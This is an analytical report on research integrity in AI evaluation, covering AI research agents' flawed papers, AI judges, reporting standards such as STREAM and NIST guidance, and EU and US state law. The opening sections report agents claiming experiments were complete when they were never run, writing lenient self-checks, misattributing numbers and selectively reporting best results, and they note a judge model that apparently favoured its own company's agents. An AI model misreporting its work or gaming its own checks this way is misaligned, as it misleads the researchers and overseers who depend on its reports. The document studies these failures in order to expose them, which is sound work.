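An agent's own checks can fail too. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete even though the agent had never scheduled four of its planned experiments. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found that 58 of the agents' self-checks had been too lenient in some respect.

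EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) sensibly concludes that reviewers should examine the agents' code and logs alongside the manuscript. Unlike Schön, who deleted his raw data, the agents left behind records that others could inspect.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined where the unsupported numbers came from. They hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions, of which 211 were reported results. Of these, 158 came from the right source, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and 6 did not appear as results in the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong place.

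One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported a competing method's score as the new method's. A third gave a figure for the extra computing operations a method needed, but the only matching number was in a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and an agent may have calculated others without saving them, so they are not necessarily invented. Searching the files for a number is also a poor test of whether it is supported. The search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers because most of them appear somewhere in the files.

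Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is misattribution, which they treat as a record-keeping problem, whereas they treat fabrication as a question of intent. This usefully corrects headlines about agents inventing data, but it goes a little too far. Their sample excluded whole numbers, so it could not include a false claim of ten runs or 400 rounds of training, and it provides little evidence about the 68 submissions with false claims of completed work. Misattribution can also be falsification if the person responsible knows the attribution is wrong, as when Schön presented one material's curve as another's.

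### Errors by the AI judge

The count of 114 is itself an estimate supplied by an AI model. Because a submission fails the check if it fails any one criterion, the count is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of criteria as failed, and the errors are independent, an honest submission with 18 criteria has a 17% chance of failing the check. With a 5% error rate, the chance is 60%.

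Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again. Claude marked only 5.4 percentage points fewer criteria as failed than the first judge did, but it passed 12 submissions instead of 6. It was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which is consistent with a preference for its own company's models, but the differences between companies could easily be due to chance. This is another reason to check Claude's ratings of Claude's role at Anthropic against ratings by people.

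Lee and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with the scientists' criticisms. The verdicts matched all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and about 80% of the other major weaknesses that the scientists mentioned and the criteria covered. But because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, it was better at finding faults the judge missed than faults it reported that weren't there. The scientists were also not asked to check the papers against the logs.

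If a submission needed to pass only 90% of the integrity criteria, 104 of the 135 would still fail. If the pass rate doubled for all the submissions, as it did with the second judge, 93 would fail. The finding that most of these papers had integrity defects is therefore reliable, but 84% is not a precise rate and may not hold for other agents.

### Other studies of research agents

Earlier work found similar problems. According to Lee and colleagues, MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of machine learning research, reported fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its tasks for coding agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, an October 2026 study by Epoch AI in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the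 researcher removed the effect of this selection. Each score was real, as with Meta's 27 private variants, but the selection made the method look better than it was.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They followed agents through two research projects, read all the raw model output and code, and found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant deceiving the reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence turned out negative. Two projects are too few to establish how often agents behave this well, but they show that false results are not inevitable.

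### Responsibility for results that no person invented

The American definition of misconduct requires a state of mind. A committee does not have to decide whether an AI agent has one, because a person chooses to publish the agent's paper or put its numbers in a grant application, and the committee can ask what that person knew. People who publish the same false result could differ greatly in what they knew.

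| What the person knew and did | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Saw in the logs that four runs were missing, but reported them as complete | Knowing falsification or fabrication |
| Knew that agents often report work they have not done, and published without opening the logs | Recklessness |
| Did not know of the risk, and published without checking | Carelessness, but not recklessness |
| Checked a reasonable sample of results against the logs and missed an error | Honest error |

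The second row is the most disputable. Someone who publishes an agent's output without checking any of it, despite knowing the risk, seems to show the indifference that recklessness requires. They might answer that they knew only of a risk with agents in general and had no reason to doubt this paper. That defence is stronger if the agent had a good record than if it had failed all 15 of its integrity checks. A finding of misconduct would also require a significant departure from accepted practice, and researchers have had little time to agree on how thoroughly to check an agent's work.

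Checking a sample takes little work, however, so doing nothing is harder to excuse. If a quarter of the numbers in a paper lack support, as in the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, the chance that ten randomly chosen numbers are all sound is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If only 5% lack support, that chance is about 60%, so a paper with few errors needs a larger sample. The person checking must also trace each number to the right experiment, not just find it somewhere in the files, and compare the list of planned experiments with the actual runs.

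The committee in Schön's case cleared colleagues who had supplied crystals or theory and trusted him with the measurements. Co-authors cannot divide responsibility this way when an AI agent does all the measuring, because there is no human colleague to trust. Whoever publishes the results has to take responsibility for the measurements. The agent's developer may be to blame for selling an unreliable product, but it did not decide to publish the paper.

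Alfaqeeh and colleagues used Claude to help with their analysis code, drafting and label review. They declare that they reviewed the content and "take full responsibility" for it. Such a statement establishes who is responsible for errors, but it does not show how carefully anyone checked the content. A list of the results that a person traced to the logs would be better evidence for readers, and for an author who later has to defend an honest mistake.

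## Reporting standards and laws for AI evaluation reports

A university can dismiss a researcher who publishes invented results, and a funder can cut off their grants. A company that pays for its own evaluation and publishes it on its website faces neither penalty. It can follow voluntary reporting standards. Since 2025, a few laws have also applied to the developers of the most powerful models, but these cover risk reports and misleading statements, and evaluators still decide how to treat estimated values.

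### Who can investigate a private evaluation

According to HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the federal rule in part 93 covers organisations that apply for or receive biomedical or behavioural research money from the Public Health Service, which includes the NIH. Other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, have their own policies for the research they support.

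If a company took an NIH grant to test a model on hospital records, part 93 would therefore cover that project but not the coding scores in the company's next release post. Even for the grant project, the company would carry out the first investigation itself, because federal policy gives that job to the institution where the research took place.

A private company can also adopt the federal definitions voluntarily. Bell Labs did so when it asked outside physicists to investigate Schön, and it published their findings. No rule requires an AI company to do the same.

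Universities usually apply their misconduct policies to all their researchers, whoever pays for the work. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint about the effect of an AI tool on more than 1,000 scientists at a large company's laboratory. The preprint reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and that the output of the best researchers nearly doubled. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and a leading economics journal invited the student to revise it for publication.

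The Wall Street Journal reported that a computer scientist approached Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025 with doubts about the laboratory and how the tool worked. MIT reviewed the paper and announced in May that it had no confidence in "the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It also asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. The student had left MIT by then. MIT cited privacy law and did not publish its evidence, so the public cannot tell from the announcement whether anyone invented the data.

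A careful reader could have found some problems in the preprint alone. One table gave an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 and marked it as significant at the 1% level. That estimate is 1.86 standard errors from zero, and a result at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But an error like this can be a simple mistake in the table. To learn whether the experiment took place, someone has to see the original records or ask the laboratory, and MIT could demand answers from its student.

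Leaderboard operators can remove a score and journals can retract a paper, but nobody outside an AI company can normally make it hand over its evaluation logs.

General laws against deception apply to companies. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and a claim can be deceptive even if the company did not mean to mislead. Securities law covers false statements to investors, though a private fraud suit usually requires proof of intent or recklessness. A company that knowingly sends false results to a federal agency risks prosecution for false statements, the charge Poehlman pleaded guilty to. These laws cover deception of customers, investors or federal agencies, so a misleading score on a research blog may fall outside all of them.

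### The STREAM criteria

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a voluntary standard for reporting whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, which they refined with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum. Many of the criteria would suit other kinds of evaluation equally well.

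The table paraphrases the ones most relevant to omitted tasks, different model versions and estimated human performance.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many the model attempted | If this was a subset, the size of the full test and how the evaluators chose the subset |
| Model version | Which version they tested, and whether it was the one released | If they tested only another version, an estimate of how its capabilities differ |
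| Test conditions | Prompts, tools, supporting software and the way they sampled answers | A detailed account, including limits on time and text |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| People in the human baseline | How many, and their qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Human results | Summary statistics | Their uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
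| Human test conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and the time people spent on a typical question |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the score | Details supporting the reason, and the main uncertainties in the comparison |

OpenAI's note about the 23 programming tasks omitted from GPT-4.1's evaluation would have earned full credit for reporting the number of items. Meta's post about Llama 4 would have earned less credit for reporting the model version, because it gave no estimate of how the experimental model differed from the downloadable one.

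McCaslin and colleagues also want evaluators to explain any change to another organisation's test, since a change can hide an improvement between models. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a form of a virology test in which each question has a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's designers later used a harder form, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which form it used, but the designers published their recommendation only after its report came out, so OpenAI could not have flagged that its form differed from the recommended one.

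Following STREAM's criteria for human baselines would have given critics much of the information they wanted from METR: who the participants were, how METR found them, what it paid them and how long they worked. The report itself must contain these details, even if another organisation did the baselining. A separate data file like METR's would not count, so an evaluator could publish the details elsewhere and still score badly under STREAM. Two of the people who wrote STREAM work at METR.

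### Estimates under STREAM

STREAM has separate criteria for evaluations with and without a human baseline. If experts supply a threshold in place of a baseline, the evaluator must describe how the experts arrived at it. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which eight biosecurity experts agree, over three rounds of discussion, that a score of 45–65% would be moderately concerning, so a reader would know that the threshold is a judgement.

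Neither set of criteria fits a baseline that mixes measured and estimated human times. An evaluator who timed people on 20 tasks and estimated the times for ten more has a human baseline, and could describe the people, their pay and their results without marking the ten estimates. The criterion on uncertainty would not reveal the estimates either. METR meets its minimum by publishing confidence intervals, but these are calculated as if every human time were exact. An additional criterion requiring evaluators to state how many of the human values are estimates, and which ones, would close this gap.

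STREAM handles scores from AI graders better. The evaluator must name the grading model and state whether anyone compared its grades with grades from people or another grader. Full credit requires a measure of agreement or, if no one made a comparison, an explanation of why not.

McCaslin and colleagues designed their criteria to assess reporting, so a report can meet all of them and still describe a poor test. They also let evaluators leave out dangerous details, such as how to modify a pathogen, if an independent body has seen the details and the report includes that body's statement about them.

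### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025 and counts how many applicable criteria each evaluation met at least partially. The best evaluation in OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20, the best in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19.

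STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, so low scores are evidence of how they usually reported evaluations at the time, not of broken promises. Reed and colleagues chose the three reports because they were unusually detailed, which suggests that typical reports were worse. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and deciding whether a report met a criterion took some judgement, but they had two people score most evaluations independently and invited the companies to object.

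Companies could easily fill many of the gaps by copying one another. For each of 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied at least partially. No report met any of the other seven, even partially. None gave an example question, described the test conditions in full, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with older Gemini models on chemical and biological tests, but gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added published human scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is much more informative than the original. But the experts had taken the harder form of the virology test and Gemini the easier one. Reed and colleagues noted this difference beside the chart, and without that note the added baseline would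 have been misleading.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. Executive Gov, a news site for government contractors, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and suitably qualified claims.

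AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance, so it cannot require evaluators to label estimated inputs. Neither the announcement nor Executive Gov's summary lists such a label among the guidance's recommendations. An evaluator could achieve the same purpose by qualifying a claim, for example by writing that a time horizon is based partly on estimated human times.

A second publication, AI 800-3, followed in February. NIST's *New Report* explains AI 800-3's main distinction, which is between how well a model does on the particular questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy).

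Suppose that a test has 100 questions, and a model always answers 50 correctly and always fails the other 50. Running the test again gives 50% every time, so the benchmark accuracy is certain. But if the 100 questions are a random sample of a larger population, another sample might contain 45 or 55 that the model can answer. The standard error of the generalized accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

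or 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. An evaluator who prints "50%" without stating which accuracy they mean leaves the reader to guess whether the uncertainty is zero or ten points either way.

NIST also recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. This recommendation comes closest to a rule about estimates. An evaluator who followed it when fitting METR's curve would have to state that the calculation treats all the human times as exact, but might not say which times were estimated rather than measured.

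AI 800-3 also warns about human estimates of difficulty. NIST analysed the answers of 22 language models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions whose writers had labelled each one by difficulty. The labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. An evaluator who uses such labels in place of measurements should therefore check them as well as disclose them.

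NIST's draft templates for documenting AI systems use the stricter word "shall", but only to define what counts as conformity for organisations that choose to claim it. Such a claim has some force, because if the company doesn't conform, it has made a false statement that others can check.

In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* invited comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, which test how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without one. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI.) ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's industry department, gives advice from a group of government bodies that includes the EU's AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The group advises evaluators to specify the system they tested and report uncertainty, limitations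 and possible sources of error. Evaluators have to work out for themselves that this includes estimated human times, which are plainly a possible source of error.

### Model reports and fines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models and assess and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who decline to sign it, as Meta did that summer, must show compliance by other means.

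Under the code, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report before putting a model on the market. In it, the developer explains how it ran and scored its tests, how the results compare with human baselines where these exist, and what it assumed about the model's use. The developer also includes at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, chosen at random, which prevents it from picking only flattering ones.

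The code has no separate rule for marking estimated values. A developer that described its tests fully would have to mention any estimated values, but mostly to the AI Office. This is because the code requires only a summary for the public, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers for breaking the rules for general-purpose models or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request from the Commission. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

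A developer can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. This is a lower standard than in American misconduct policy, where carelessness is not enough. If an employee copies ten estimated times into a table headed "measured", and the company sends the table to the Commission without checking it, the Commission could treat that as negligence, while an American misconduct committee might call it an honest error.

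### False statements under California and New York law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risks include the risk that a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

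New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that follow California's law closely and reduce the maximum fines.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as first passed | New York's RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or how the company manages it | To "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in the required documents | Materially false or misleading statements, on California's model |
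| State of mind | None specified, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances | Knowledge | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for companies above the revenue threshold | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Replaced by the amendments | In force from January 1, 2027 |

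California's exemption requires a company to have acted both in good faith and reasonably. A manager who sincerely believes an estimate that no competent evaluator would accept meets only the first condition. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Because $1 million is small for companies with billions in revenue, the publicity from a lawsuit would probably deter them more.

Neither state requires companies to mark estimates, but an unmarked estimate could still make a statement misleading. If a company wrote that people had needed 40 hours for a step in making a pathogen, and therefore judged the risk low, it would matter a great deal that the figure was an estimate and nobody had been timed. The word "materially" limits the law to falsehoods that matter, so an unmarked estimate that barely affected the risk assessment would probably not violate it.

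The state laws focus on catastrophic risk, so they don't cover most of the scores described earlier. Meta used its chatbot rating for Llama 4, and OpenAI its early mathematics score for o3, to advertise what the models could do. Companies have a reason to exaggerate such abilities in advertising, but in a risk report they may prefer to make a model look weaker. The state laws cover understatement in risk reports and leave exaggeration in advertising to ordinary consumer and securities law.

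SB 53 also protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers. This protection could matter more than the fines, because outsiders can rarely discover that a measurement never took place. For example, Walter DeNino, who exposed Poehlman, worked in his laboratory.

Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that companies may use their best models internally for weeks before release. It proposes a single reporting standard to cover the risks of internal use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. With one standard, companies would not have to write three reports, and it would be harder for them to describe the same evidence differently to each regulator. The standard would also be a convenient place to add a rule about estimates.

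### The promised auditors

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. These steps implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the six companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

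An auditor could compare the published numbers with the logs, check that a score belongs to the released model, and ask who timed the people, which readers of an evaluation report cannot do. Checks of this kind on the papers by AI agents revealed runs that had never taken place. How much the audits help will depend on whether they cover evaluation reports and on what the auditors may publish. Auditors will also have a reason to avoid offending the companies, because the companies will choose and pay them.

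### How METR disclosed what Anthropic withheld

METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a useful example of how to publish conclusions when the client controls the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the METR team spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed staff surveys and data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included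 other companies' models.

Readers can therefore see that "twice as fast" is an estimate that varies considerably with the method. To make up for the redactions, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without that warning, a reader might assume that anyone who saw the evidence would agree with METR.

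METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses a report that Anthropic published in August, which METR could compare with a private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

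METR's criticism is fair, because readers could not tell how close the central estimate was to two, or that Anthropic itself thought the true figure might be higher. A range would have shown both. The public sentence does match the central estimate, so it is hard to call false, and Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high supports a defence of good faith.

Disclosure has improved since METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that that report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. In November, readers learned who had removed evidence, why, and whether the conclusions depended on it.

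California's law requires something similar of the companies themselves. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they must publish, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, which preserves the kind of records that an investigator would need and that Schön had deleted.

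### A disclosure table for estimated task times

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model attempts 30 programming tasks six times each. People completed 20 of the tasks under timed conditions. Eight took 15 minutes, eight took an hour and four took four hours. Two engineers estimated that each of the other ten would take 16 hours.

The model succeeds in 43 of 48 attempts at the 15-minute tasks, 36 of 48 at the one-hour tasks, 12 of 24 at the four-hour tasks and 15 of 60 at the estimated ones. The evaluator fits an S-shaped curve like METR's and publishes this table directly below the chart.

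| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model | The released version, with the same tools that customers have |
| Tasks | 30 planned, 30 run, none omitted |
| Measured human times | 20 tasks; 52 successes in 75 timed attempts by 18 professional programmers, paid by the hour |
| Estimated human times | 10 tasks, shown as hollow points in the chart and marked in the data file |
| Reason for the gaps | Nobody finished seven of the tasks within the eight-hour limit; timing the other three would have cost too much |
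| Method of estimation | Two engineers studied each task and a working solution, and agreed on a time before seeing the model's results |
| Check on the estimates | The engineers also estimated eight of the timed tasks without seeing the times; six estimates were within a factor of two |
| 50% time horizon | 4.0 hours (95% interval 2.5 to 6.3, treating attempts as independent and human times as exact) |
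| Horizon from the 20 measured tasks alone | 4.0 hours |
| Horizon if all ten estimates are halved | 2.9 hours |
| Horizon if all ten estimates are doubled | 5.4 hours |
| Withheld | The instructions for two tasks, to keep them out of training data; an outside evaluator has read them |

Halving the estimated task times lowers the horizon from 4.0 hours to 2.9, and doubling them raises it to 5.4. Removing the estimated tasks leaves the horizon at 4.0 hours, partly because the model's results happen to lie close to one smooth curve. The remaining, measured tasks contain no evidence about tasks longer than four hours. The check on the estimates is also weaker than it looks, because it used eight tasks that people had finished within four hours, while the ten estimates are for tasks four times as long.
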